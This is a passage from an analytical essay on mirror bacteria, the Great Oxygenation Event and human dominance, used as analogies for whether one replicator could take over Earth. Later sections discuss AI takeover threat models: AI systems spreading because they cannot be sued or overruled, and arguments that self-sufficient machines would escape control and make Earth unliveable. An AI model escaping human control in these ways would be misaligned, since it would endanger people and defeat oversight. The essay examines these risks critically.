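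The advantage of a mirror bacterium is that far fewer things could kill it. A virus multiplies by getting a cell to read the virus's genes, and a mirror cell could not read them. Microbes that graze on bacteria might fail to digest mirror cells, and most of the antibiotics that microbes use against one another might not work on them. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators, which may understate the difference. European plants in the United States left most of their fungal diseases behind, but American fungi could still infect some of them, whereas no existing virus could infect a mirror bacterium.

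Immune systems also recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade them and infect a wide range of animals and plants. Infected animals could then carry the bacteria to new places. Any that lived in soil or water would have a reservoir there, so they would not die out as vulnerable species became rare.

Adamala and colleagues wrote that they "cannot rule out" that mirror bacteria would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They added that a mirror bacterium confined to fewer hosts and habitats could still do irreversible harm. They gave no probability for either outcome.

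### A model in which the newcomer starves

The most direct challenge came in a May 2026 preprint, a paper posted before journal review. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Solé and colleagues (2026) modelled populations of ordinary and mirror organisms competing for resources. They concluded that the widespread establishment of mirror life is "highly unlikely", because it would find too little usable food and established organisms would outcompete it. Ricard Solé had also led the 2024 review that conjectured that parasites are inevitable.

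Competition theory explains why the residents have such an advantage. Ordinary bacteria can eat both the nutrients that have no handedness and the handed ones that other organisms produce, while a mirror bacterium can live only on the first kind. The handed nutrients support a large resident population, which draws the shared nutrients below the mirror bacterium's R* (the level it needs to sustain itself). The mirror bacterium would therefore fail even if nothing attacked it.

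Pla-Mauri and colleagues also cited the fact that nobody has found a shadow biosphere of unrelated microbes, which might suggest that alternative forms of life cannot persist alongside the usual one. They added that diverse communities can act as a "firewall" against invaders. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reported their conclusion without its conditions, saying that natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild.

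### The objection about deaths

In July 2026, six scientists posted *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026), a public response to the preprint's second version. Five had signed the *Science* warning, including Richard Lenski, who began the long experiment with *E. coli*. The sixth, Damon Binder, had worked on the longer technical report that accompanied it. The six called the models a valuable contribution but argued that Pla-Mauri and colleagues had misdescribed what the models show.

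Several of the models in the main text assume that ordinary and mirror bacteria die at the same rate. One represents a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of food and an outflow that carries away both kinds alike. If death rates are equal, the kind that gets less food must lose, as Tilman's theory had long predicted. But the *Science* warning depended on the assumption that mirror bacteria would escape many of the things that kill ordinary ones.

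Pla-Mauri and colleagues did include such a cause of death in another model, where a predator eats only the ordinary bacteria, and there the mirror bacteria could invade. The predator keeps the ordinary bacteria too scarce to use up the shared food, just as a virus that attacks a stronger alga can let a weaker one survive. An additional model, in the preprint's supplementary material, covers deaths from antibiotics and other microbial weapons. According to Agashe and colleagues, it also predicts invasion over a wide range of conditions, yet the main text has only one sentence about the supplementary models.

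The second version of the preprint plays down the predator result, describing invasion as likely mainly in ecosystems that are already degraded or where a predator suppresses the residents unusually strongly despite plentiful food. Agashe and colleagues reply that such suppression is normal. They write that viruses, grazers, rival microbes and immune defences often cause most microbial deaths in surface waters, active soils, microbial films and hosts' bodies.

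They also reject the two observations about nature. The missing shadow biosphere is weak evidence, in their view, because the simpler explanation is that evolution had no route from existing life to mirror life. They agree that diversity can make invasion harder, but point out that species still invade the tropics frequently.

Pla-Mauri and colleagues had already revised the preprint once, partly in response to earlier comments from the same critics. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published a reply to the July comment or a journal version of the paper.

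### What the two sides agree on

Both groups accept that mirror bacteria could invade a habitat if, while still rare there, they reproduced faster than they died, which is the standard condition of positive invasion fitness. Both also agree that poor nutrition would slow their reproduction. The groups disagree about how bacteria die in real habitats, and therefore about how many deaths mirror bacteria would avoid.

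When the resident population is stable, its births match its deaths, so a newcomer that avoids a certain share of those deaths can spread if its growth rate is lower than the residents' by less than that share. If enemies cause most deaths in a pond, a mirror bacterium could grow at less than half the usual rate and still spread. If nearly all deaths come from starvation, heat or being washed away, even slightly slower growth would stop it from spreading.

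The habitats at greatest risk may be rich, crowded, diverse ones, which are usually expected to be the hardest to invade. They contain many viruses and grazers, so a newcomer that these enemies cannot harm gains the most there. In a poor habitat with few enemies, escaping them is less of an advantage, and the pessimistic assumptions about food matter more.

General models still support that expectation for ordinary newcomers. In *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026), which is not about mirror life, a new species can invade only if it benefits enough from its interactions with the residents, and the benefit it needs rises with their total population. Diverse communities hold larger populations, so they usually keep newcomers out. The result would apply to mirror bacteria only if they interacted with other species much as ordinary invaders do, and the *Science* warning gives reasons to think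 they would not.

### How much evidence there is

Nobody can measure how fast a mirror bacterium would grow or die, but researchers have tested some mirror molecules. Cooper and Sweere describe an experiment in which researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted about a day. The organisms in the pond evidently had trouble breaking down the mirror DNA, which supports the claim that mirror cells would escape much digestion. But unlike a molecule, a bacterium also has to find food and survive drying and changes in temperature.

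The evidence on ordinary bacteria is better for some habitats than for others. Agashe and colleagues cite measurements of viral infection in the surface ocean, and Cooper and Sweere describe viruses as the most common cause of bacterial death. But the comparison also depends on how much growth a mirror bacterium would lose in a given habitat, which can't be inferred from a high death rate from enemies there.

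Scientists who discussed the matter at a workshop in Washington in September 2025 were far from agreement. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the National Academies' record of the workshop, lists points made by individual speakers, which the organisers did not treat as a consensus. One speaker, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking and that views varied. The open questions included whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments and whether natural predators could eat them. Kevin Esvelt and Vaughn Cooper, who both signed the *Science* warning and the later comment, were among those who raised the second question.

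Cooper also co-wrote the *Microbial Primer*, so it does not independently support the warning. His co-author Jolien Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to promote discussion of these risks. Their reasoning has to be judged on its merits, and it is sound on the main point. Pla-Mauri and colleagues assumed equal death rates in the models that most clearly exclude mirror bacteria, and their predator model gives a different answer. The models therefore do not justify their conclusion that invasion is "highly unlikely". The warning's more modest claim, that invasion is plausible, still holds, but neither side has the measurements needed to estimate how likely invasion is.

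### Enemies that arrive later

Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to adapt faster than the ordinary organisms that might evolve to eat them. Mirror bacteria would be surrounded by unfamiliar food from the start, so any mutation that helped them use it would bring a large benefit. Ordinary microbes would gain from digesting mirror cells only once those cells were common. Grazers might eventually adapt to eat mirror bacteria, but Cooper and Sweere think natural selection is highly unlikely to produce a virus that can infect mirror bacteria.

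Parasites could also evolve from the mirror bacteria themselves, as they did among RNA molecules and the programs in Tierra. These parasites would share their hosts' handedness. Nobody knows how long they would take to evolve, and the mirror bacteria could do a great deal of damage first.

Even a predator that lived on mirror bacteria would probably not eliminate them. Cooper and Sweere explain that in a well-mixed population, a specialist predator cannot drive its prey extinct by itself, because its numbers collapse as the prey becomes scarce, and the surviving prey then recover. Local extinction is still possible. In a small or divided population, the last prey may die before the predators do, as in some of Gause's tubes, and a predator with other food can keep hunting scarce prey, as Guam's snakes did. But neither situation is likely to eliminate a microbe from the whole planet.

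By the same reasoning, an effective enemy would tend to make mirror bacteria rarer without eliminating them, much as the moth did with Australia's prickly pear. Other organisms could then use the resources the bacteria no longer consumed.

### One newcomer becoming many

Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to diversify as they colonise new niches, "in essence founding a new branch of life". Mirror bacteria could not use DNA from ordinary organisms, but their lineages could exchange genes with one another, which would help useful adaptations spread. If mirror life ever became common everywhere, it would do so as many kinds of organism, as LUCA's descendants did.

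### Invasion, extinction and filling every niche

Public discussion tends to conflate three predictions that need separate evidence: that mirror bacteria would invade many habitats, that they would cause mass extinction, and that they would fill every niche. The *Science* warning treats the first as a serious possibility. WHO refers more narrowly to colonising "some external environments". Even if mirror bacteria failed to settle anywhere, they would not necessarily be safe. *Models of Ecological Fitting* describes cases where a newcomer disrupts a community without becoming established, and Agashe and colleagues note that hosts could keep reintroducing mirror bacteria to places where they could not sustain themselves.

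A wide invasion would not be enough to cause mass extinction. Introduced plants have settled on islands around the world but caused few known extinctions among native plants. Mirror bacteria would also have to kill their hosts, and keep killing them as the hosts became rare. The warning considers lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes the technical report behind it as saying that mirror bacteria could drive "vulnerable" plants and animals to extinction. Neither statement predicts that most species would disappear. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some people have gone further, saying mirror cells could "end all life on Earth".

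The warning is not that mirror bacteria would fill every niche, and its argument does not imply this. Bacteria cannot fill the niche of an oak or an eagle. Many niches, such as those of gut microbes and pollinating insects, also exist only because ordinary animals and plants do.

If mirror bacteria could invade many habitats, that would show that a newcomer can spread despite being worse than the residents at using resources, provided it escapes whatever keeps the residents in check. An AI system that ran businesses less efficiently than people do might likewise spread if it could not be sued, taxed or arrested. The premise that the limits on dominance are general would then need a qualification, because enemies limit only the newcomers they can recognise and attack.

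If Pla-Mauri and colleagues are right, scarcity alone can stop a newcomer that nothing can attack. That would strengthen the premise but offer little reassurance about AI. Mirror bacteria would lack food because they could not use most of what resident organisms eat, whereas AI systems run on the same electricity, chips and money as the human organisations around them, and people willingly supply these resources.

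If mirror bacteria caused a mass extinction, even one that killed most people, it would still count as partial disruption as long as other populations survived. It would not refute the premise that no replicator has achieved total dominance, and neither side in this dispute expects an outcome that would. Like the record of snakes and weeds, the fate of mirror bacteria would be very weak evidence about control, because bacteria cannot plan.

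### Policy in 2026

Policy has moved towards prevention while scientists continue to disagree about the size of the risk. Policy advice generally distinguishes mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting medicines, from mirror organisms that can reproduce. WHO does not treat the molecules as a focus of concern but says mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm.

*Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, puts mirror life at least a decade away and recommends a global forum to define "red lines" for research. The board wants international safeguards in place well before anyone could make such an organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary moratorium, according to The Biologist. GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reported in July that two non-governmental groups, the Nuclear Threat Initiative in the United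 States and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, had issued a joint statement that such organisms "should never be created".

The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report on the country's defences against biological threats, lists mirror biology among the longer-term developments whose risks the government intends to identify and reduce. It also warns that AI, automated laboratories and better methods of making DNA could eventually bring significant advances in the field. If they do, it may become possible to make mirror bacteria sooner than estimated.

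None of these statements and plans is a binding international ban. An expert group described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations on where governments and scientific institutions could set limits. People also disagree about how broad those limits should be. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel in Geneva where the science adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework that tries to anticipate every danger.

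## How oxygen from one group of microbes changed the planet

A waste gas can harm organisms that its producers never meet, whereas a mirror bacterium would have to reach an organism to infect it. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen released by microbes began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. Scientists call this the Great Oxidation (or Oxygenation) Event. People cite it against the argument from ecology because one group of microbes changed the conditions of life for nearly everything else.

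### How oxygen built up

The microbes were cyanobacteria, which still live in seas, lakes and damp soil. Like plants, they use the energy in light to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter, and they get the electrons they need by splitting water. Oxygen is left over:

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for organic matter. Other photosynthetic bacteria take electrons from substances such as hydrogen sulphide and release no oxygen. Cyanobacteria take them from water, which is far more plentiful, so they could grow in many more places.

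Photosynthesis produces oxygen and organic matter. When the organic matter decays or an animal eats it, the reaction runs backwards and uses up the oxygen. Some oxygen remains in the air only if sediment buries part of the organic matter first.

On the early Earth, even this surplus disappeared into chemical sinks, substances that react with oxygen. *Earth's first breath* (2026), an article from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, names iron dissolved in the oceans and volcanic gases as two of them. Suppose the sinks could absorb 100 units of oxygen a year. A surplus of 99 units would leave almost no oxygen in the air, but with a surplus of 101, one unit would accumulate every year. Real sinks don't behave this simply, but a small change in the balance could still end a very long period in which the air hardly changed.

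*The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* describes several kinds of rock that record the rise in oxygen. Older river sandstones contain grains of uraninite, a mineral that oxygen destroys, but later ones do not. Red beds, which are land sediments coloured by rusted iron, begin to appear. Older rocks also contain an unusual mixture of sulphur isotopes that sunlight could produce only in air with almost no oxygen. Models of that process put the oxygen level before the rise at about a hundred-thousandth of today's or lower.

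The new atmosphere still had too little oxygen for a human to survive. Estimates range from about 0.1 to 10 per cent of today's level. According to *Adaptation to life on land at high O2*, oxygen stayed low for almost two billion years and reached modern levels only around the time plants spread over land.

Oxygen may also have changed the climate, because it helps remove methane, a strong greenhouse gas, from the air. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* links the loss of methane to several severe ice ages around the same time. In some of them, ice came close to the Equator.

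### How long the delay lasted

Nobody knows how long cyanobacteria had been releasing oxygen before it built up. Most estimates of their age come from molecular clocks, which use genetic differences to estimate when lineages separated. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* places the first oxygen-producing cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 billion years ago, while *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* estimates 3.2 to 2.8 billion. The delay could therefore have been very short or several hundred million years long.

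Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025), in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, argue for a very short delay. They point out that the oldest fossils identified as cyanobacteria are only about 1.9 billion years old, and that researchers who believe in a long delay have not agreed on its cause, with proposals including stronger sinks, a phosphorus shortage and iron poisoning of the cyanobacteria. Trost and colleagues also cite a simple model in which new oxygen producers could overwhelm the sinks within about 100,000 years.

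Evidence from rocks has not settled the matter. In 2007, two studies reported a brief "whiff" of oxygen in the Mount McRae Shale, an Australian rock about 2.5 billion years old. A later analysis, described in Cosmos' *Rock sample rewrites atmospheric history*, concluded that fluids had carried the signs of oxygen into the rock hundreds of millions of years after it formed. Some supporters of the original finding have published a rebuttal, and their critics have replied.

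Bacteria that use oxygen are another kind of evidence, since they would have had no reason to evolve without it. The Hong Kong researchers, led by Luo Haiwei, trained a machine-learning model on about 80,000 bacterial genomes to distinguish oxygen users from other bacteria by 40 genes. They date the first oxygen users to about 2.7 billion years ago and think these bacteria lived in pockets of oxygen, from millimetres to metres across, such as in bacterial mats. *Molecular clock evidence for an Archean diversification of heme-copper oxygen reductase enzymes*, published by Husain, Shang and colleagues in January 2026, traces a major family of oxygen-using enzymes back even further. If that is right, early oxygen users were removing oxygen and may have prolonged the delay before it built up.

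Trost and colleagues reply that such clocks can mislead because bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria. If an old group acquired an oxygen-using gene recently, the group's age is weak evidence of the gene's age. They found one type of oxygen-using enzyme in 41 separate groups and inferred at least 124 such transfers from its family tree. They conclude that these enzymes arose at or after the Great Oxygenation Event and then spread from group to group.

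Both sides assumed part of their answer. Trost and colleagues assumed that no oxygen-using enzyme could be older than the event. Husain and colleagues required the common ancestor of their enzyme family to be at least 2.75 billion years old, well before the event. The evidence for small, early pockets of oxygen is suggestive but does not establish that the delay was long.

### Was it a mass extinction?

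Popular accounts often say that oxygen killed most of the life on Earth. In Discover's *Earth's First Stable Dose of Oxygen Nearly Ended All Life*, the biogeochemist Simon Poulton says one could call oxygen's rise "the biggest poisoning event of Earth's history". *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* goes further and describes one of the most disastrous extinctions ever. But it also says oxygen rose to roughly today's level about two billion years ago, which is far above most estimates.

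Oxygen was dangerous to microbes that had no defences against it. It readily picks up single electrons inside a cell and becomes superoxide, a highly reactive molecule. Oxygen also damages the iron-sulphur clusters that many enzymes need. Anaerobes, organisms that live without oxygen, depend heavily on these enzymes, and many stop growing or die when exposed to air.

Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, find little direct evidence of mass extinction among microbes 2.4 billion years ago, though they think it reasonable to infer that a great many died. Palaeontologists recognise the great animal extinctions because thousands of kinds of shell and bone disappear from the rocks, but microbes from that time left very few fossils, and hardly any that would identify a species.

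Family trees cannot show how many lineages died out when oxygen rose, because they include only lineages with living descendants. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025), in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, inferred that most major groups of bacteria began as anaerobes and started using oxygen after it rose. They used the rise in oxygen to calibrate their dates, so the timing they inferred is not wholly independent evidence. If these groups are as old as the study estimates, they must have survived the rise, but the number of lineages that did not is unknown.

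Some microbes may have had defences against oxygen before levels rose. In the 2002 book *Oxygen*, the science writer Nick Lane argued that sunlight had always made a little oxygen by breaking up water vapour, so life had adapted to it long before then. The reviewer for American Scientist (2003), who had largely accepted the "oxygen holocaust", learned much from this argument but wanted to hear more from the other side. More recently, *Adaptation of Fe-S Cluster Assembly to Rising O2 Levels over Geological Time* dated a protein that helps cells build iron–sulphur clusters to about 2.67 billion years ago, and interpreted it as an early response to traces of oxygen.

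Anaerobes also still had oxygen-free places to live. The air held so little oxygen that much of the deep ocean had none, and even today mud can lack oxygen a few millimetres down. Most likely, many anaerobes died out or retreated from sunlit surfaces while others survived below. Calling this a mass extinction is a guess, because nobody has counted how many kinds were lost.

### The later fall in productivity

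A discovery about the end of the Great Oxygenation Event has added to the confusion. In *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019) studied crystals of barite, a sulphate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in Hudson Bay. The sulphate formed about 2.02 billion years ago and contains some oxygen from the air of that time.

Researchers can use that oxygen to estimate how much photosynthesis was going on. Reactions in the upper atmosphere leave oxygen gas slightly short of one isotope, oxygen-17, while photosynthesis adds oxygen without this shortage, so the shortage grows when photosynthesis falls. In the Belcher crystals, the shortage was three to four times the average in sulphates from the Great Oxygenation Event.

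Hodgskiss and colleagues calculated that photosynthesis had fallen by more than 80 per cent, even if atmospheric oxygen had stayed the same. They thought a tenfold fall was more likely. If oxygen had previously been very high, the fall could have been nearly 200-fold, though they doubted that the earlier biosphere could have been that productive. The fall took less than 39 to 90 million years. They suggested that nutrients, probably phosphorus, had become scarce.

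EcoWatch's *Mass Extinction Event 2 Billion Years Ago Killed 99% of Life* reported this as a mass extinction. The headline figure resembles the most extreme estimate of the fall in productivity, which is not a count of deaths. If every species of photosynthetic microbe became ten times rarer, productivity could fall by 90 per cent without any extinctions. Hodgskiss and colleagues note that the end of the event "is not considered a major biotic event". The fall in productivity came more than 300 million years after oxygen first built up, and they attribute it to a lack of nutrients rather than poisoning by oxygen.

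### Who gained from the oxygen

Many of the organisms that gained most from oxygen were not cyanobacteria. Unrelated bacteria acquired the ability to use oxygen, which releases much more energy from food. The University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it*, a summary of the study by Davín and colleagues, reports that oxygen-using lineages then diversified faster than anaerobic ones. One oxygen-using lineage gave rise to mitochondria, the parts of animal, plant and fungal cells that use oxygen to release energy. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* explains that the ancestor of mitochondria belonged to the alphaproteobacteria, a different group from the cyanobacteria.

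Anaerobes survived too. They thrive in mud, swamps and the intestines of animals, including humans, whose ancestors could not have evolved without oxygen. The microbes that cause botulism and those that make swamp gas are anaerobes.

*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* describes a modern sulphur-rich site where the microbial community is extremely diverse in the oxygen-free parts and much less diverse in the water exposed to oxygen. The study attributes the difference to oxygen and suggests that oxygen restricted ancient lineages in a similar way. But the comparison is between mud and open water, which also differ in other ways, and comparing two living communities cannot show how many lineages died out.

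Oxygen seems to have limited even the cyanobacteria that produced it. Many of them obtain nitrogen from the air with an enzyme that oxygen disables. Trost and colleagues propose that this harm to the producers is why oxygen levelled off at about 2 per cent of the atmosphere, or a tenth of today's level. Other researchers attribute the plateau to a shortage of phosphorus.

### How chloroplasts complicate the story

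Plants and algae photosynthesise in chloroplasts, small green bodies inside their cells that descend from cyanobacteria. More than a billion years ago, a larger cell took in a cyanobacterium without digesting it, and the two lineages have reproduced together ever since.

That makes the cyanobacteria look much more dominant. Their lineage now performs almost all the photosynthesis on Earth, on land as well as in water. It is present in every green leaf, and its descendants inside land plants helped raise oxygen to modern levels.

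But chloroplasts are a poor example of a replicator taking over. A chloroplast has lost most of its ancestor's genes, cannot live outside the cell, and depends on proteins encoded in the cell's nucleus. An oak descends mainly from the host cell, which was not a cyanobacterium. Chloroplasts spread so widely by becoming part of other organisms, and their lineage still does not occupy the niches of fungi, animals or the anaerobes in mud.

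### The by-product route

The event shows that a lineage can transform the environment of all the others through a by-product, without occupying every niche. This by-product route requires a waste product that spreads far beyond its producers, in larger amounts than the surroundings can absorb. The producers need not compete with the organisms they harm, or even live near them.

Defenders reply that this was slow poisoning, not a takeover, and they are correct as far as the first premise goes. Cyanobacteria gained nothing from most of the deaths, and no replicator filled every niche, so the event counts as partial disruption. Cyanobacteria also lacked control, since they could not choose how much oxygen to release or which organisms would live with it.

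The distinction matters little to the victims, though, since an anaerobe on a sunlit mat died whether or not a cyanobacterium took its place. A new replicator might destroy a species' niche even if it could never displace the species from it. Neither the first premise nor the limits on competition covered earlier therefore guarantee that a new replicator will leave intact the conditions that others need.

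### Would self-sustaining machines make Earth unliveable?

Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI risk, makes an argument of this kind about machines in *The Control Problem* (Remmelt, 2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Ellen claims that nobody could safely contain the worldwide effects of "self-sufficient learning machinery", meaning AI systems and all the mines, factories and power plants needed to maintain and replace them. Ellen credits the technical reasoning to Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist.

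*The convergent dynamic we missed*, another of Ellen's posts, observes that humans need something close to room temperature throughout their lives, while hardware is made at extreme heat from materials that stay inert under ordinary conditions. Machine parts affect their surroundings in countless ways, and any effect that helps the parts last or multiply will become more common, whether or not a system intended it. Ellen argues that no control system could track more than a small fraction of these effects, so over time the machinery would create conditions that suit it and kill people. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a later series of posts on the theory, concludes that building such a system safely is impossible in principle.

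Mitchell Porter, a critic, introduced the comparison with oxygen in the discussion below *The Control Problem*. Porter restated the argument as a claim that a machine ecology would displace the biological one, just as oxygen-using life "is believed to have wiped out" most of the anaerobic ecosystem before it. Ellen accepted this as a good summary. The history is shaky, because nobody knows whether most anaerobes died out, and the oxygen-using organisms had not made the oxygen.

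Porter thought the pressure from machines' physical needs was real but saw no proof that it must prevail. Machines could go elsewhere in the solar system, or they might form partnerships with living things, as organisms have done before. An AI could acquire something like an instinct against pollution, much as a child does through toilet training, and a society of AIs could keep a rule against exploiting others, just as many Hindus refuse to eat cows. Porter added that a superintelligence might keep such restraints in place for aeons with many independent safeguards, all of which would have to fail at once.

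Ellen replied that some machines would stay on Earth even if others left, and that partnerships last only while both sides have something to offer. Humans would have nothing that self-sufficient machines needed. Restraint would have to hold across nearly all the machines, because those that ignored it could keep growing. A commenter on *What if alignment is not enough*, a 2024 summary of the argument, disagreed about control, arguing that a more intelligent system could devote more resources to backups and correct small errors before they added up.

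Porter has the stronger argument in the dispute over impossibility. Ellen shows that selection could act on effects that a control system misses, but not that those effects must add up to a lethal environment. Another difficulty is that a colder or drier planet might suit all machines, including those that did nothing to bring it about, so selection would not particularly favour those that used their resources to cause the change.

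The oxygen precedent suggests a simpler version of the argument that avoids this difficulty. Cyanobacteria spread because splitting water benefited them, and the change in the air was a side effect. Machines could likewise ruin conditions for people through waste from an activity that benefited them, without being selected for causing that ruin. This makes Ellen's outcome easier to imagine, but no more inevitable. It would still depend on what the waste was, how much the machines produced, and whether anyone could make them stop.

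### How much time the victims had

A change that is slow for microbes can be fast for people, because microbes have much shorter generations. Even if oxygen overwhelmed the sinks in 100,000 years, a bacterium that divided once a day would have had more than 36 million generations in that time, while humans would have had about 4,000. If machines changed the air or the climate over 200 years, people would have only about eight generations, far too few to evolve a tolerance for it. Humans have already caused a change this fast without AI, by adding carbon dioxide to the air.

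Unlike anaerobes, people can measure a waste product and restrict it, but this protects them only while they can enforce the restriction. If AI systems ran the industry and could not be overruled, the outcome would depend on what those systems chose to do, and the risk from by-products would become a question of control.

The sinks also make an early absence of harm unreliable evidence of safety. If the long delay was real, cyanobacteria produced oxygen for hundreds of millions of years while the air contained almost none. Damage from a growing machine economy might likewise appear only after the sinks were full, so anyone watching for it would need to measure what the economy released and how much more its surroundings could absorb.

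## Humans as one species in many niches

Humans occupy far more land than any other mammal species and often decide whether other large animals live or die, whereas cyanobacteria could not choose which organisms would survive the oxygen they released. Humans are the strongest counterexample to the claim that no single type of organism can succeed almost everywhere, and the model for a well-known argument that AI could take control.

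### How one species can specialise in many ways

Ecologists distinguish generalists, which use many foods and tolerate many conditions, from specialists, which do well in a narrow range. Roberts and Stewart (2018) argued in *Defining the 'generalist specialist' niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens* that humans are both. The species lives in very different environments, but it consists of specialised populations, such as mammoth hunters in the Arctic and foragers in mountain rainforest.

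Most organisms specialise through genetic change, while human populations do it mainly by learning. Children in the Arctic can learn to sew fur clothing and hunt seals, and an adult who moves south can take off the furs and learn to farm. Learning avoids many of the trade-offs that stop one body from being good at everything. People can put their tools down, so they avoid the burden of idle machinery that KirkJobSluder described in the 2006 thread. Nobody has to master every skill, as long as someone in the group remembers each one.

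Stewart thinks cooperation between unrelated people also helped (Max Planck Society, *Homo sapiens' secret of success*, 2018). Groups that shared food and traded over long distances could adjust to a bad season or a change in climate and outcompete other human species.

*Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (Perreault, 2026) estimates how much faster humans spread than a typical mammal would have. Perreault mapped the ranges of nearly 6,000 mammal species and compared the area each lineage covered with its age, number of species and variety of body sizes, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. By this estimate, a typical mammal lineage would need 88 million years, and would split into about 2,200 species, before it covered as much land as humans do. Humans took about 300,000 years and remained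 one species, with less genetic diversity than some single populations of chimpanzees. The grey wolf, which comes closest, covers half as much land.

The calculation measures the gap but does not identify its cause. Alex Mesoudi, a cultural evolution researcher who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key factor but cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination of these might matter more.

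Researchers also dispute how unusual *Homo sapiens* was. Roberts and Stewart found no reliable evidence that earlier human species lived outside mixtures of forest and grassland, and accepted that such evidence could disprove their proposal. Mercader, Akuku and colleagues (2025) have since reported such evidence from Tanzania in *Homo erectus adapted to steppe-desert climate extremes one million years ago*. This suggests that the two species differed in degree, although one dry site does not show that *Homo erectus* could live in as wide a range of environments as *Homo sapiens*, which also settled the Arctic and Tibet.

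The timing somewhat supports the idea that flexibility mattered. Hallett and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, found that people began using a wider range of habitats within Africa before the migration about 50,000 years ago that gave all living Eurasians most of their ancestry. Earlier migrants, who apparently left Africa during wet periods when the deserts were green, contributed little or nothing to later populations.

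Humans are an awkward case for the argument from ecology because their genes stayed alike while their ways of life diverged. Popular Archaeology's *How humans took over the planet* quotes Perreault comparing this divergence to the burst of new species that can follow when a lineage reaches new habitats. Nearly identical bodies spread across the planet long before any single way of life did. Identical copies of an AI model with different tools and instructions might spread in a similar way.

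### How much of the living world is human

By weight, humans make up about one part in 9,000 of life on Earth. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, combined hundreds of studies to estimate the carbon in each major group:

| Group | Carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| Arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) | about 1 |
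| Fish | 0.7 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

The figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of it would be more than 100 times the figure for humans. Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, contain almost as much carbon as all the people in the world.

Humans and their domesticated animals make up most of the world's mammals by weight. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon et al., 2023) estimates that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes in total and livestock 630 million. A later study from the same laboratory traced the totals back to 1850 and found that wild mammals have since fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). African elephants alone weighed roughly as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals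 do now. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that wild mammals made up around half of all mammal weight in 1850 and roughly 5 per cent in 2020.

Humans and livestock have added to the total weight of mammals as well as replacing wild ones. Bar-On and colleagues estimated a fourfold increase in that total since before the large extinctions of the last ice age. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that this figure relies on a very uncertain estimate of early mammal numbers, an uncertainty that many people who repeat the comparison ignore.

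### Land and plant growth

People use about 64 per cent of the world's land, based on the areas in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025). Towns and roads cover about 1 per cent, crops 12 per cent, managed forests 15 per cent and grazing land 36 per cent. The grazing figure is generous because it includes all the land left over after the researchers mapped every other use, and some of that land may have few grazing animals.

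The share of plant growth that humans take is a better measure of how much they leave for other species. According to Matej and colleagues, plants would add about 62 billion tonnes of carbon each year if nobody used the land. In 2020 people harvested or destroyed 10.3 billion tonnes of growth, and another 1.4 billion never grew because fields, pastures and buildings had replaced more productive vegetation. Together these come to 19 per cent of the potential growth. The share was 68 per cent on cropland and 36 per cent across Europe.

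Humans take a fifth of the plant growth on land, a very large share for a species that makes up so little of life. Most of that fifth does not feed people directly. It includes animal feed, timber and crop waste. The other four-fifths remains available to other species.

### The species that humans have removed

Roughly half of all land mammal species weighing more than 40 kilograms died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. Bar-On and colleagues say that human activity contributed, though researchers still argue about how much was due to changes in climate. More recently, *Circling the drain*, a 2022 review of the extinction crisis, counts slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over about 520 years, which is around 1 per cent of known vertebrates. Many other extinctions, particularly of small invertebrates, have probably gone unrecorded.

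All other human species are extinct. They lived more like modern humans than any other animals did, so competition theory would predict that they were in the most danger. But they were not entirely replaced. Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

### One eradication that worked and one that failed

Humans have not eliminated bacteria or insects, and could not live without them. Most of their attempts to eliminate particular microbes and pests have failed.

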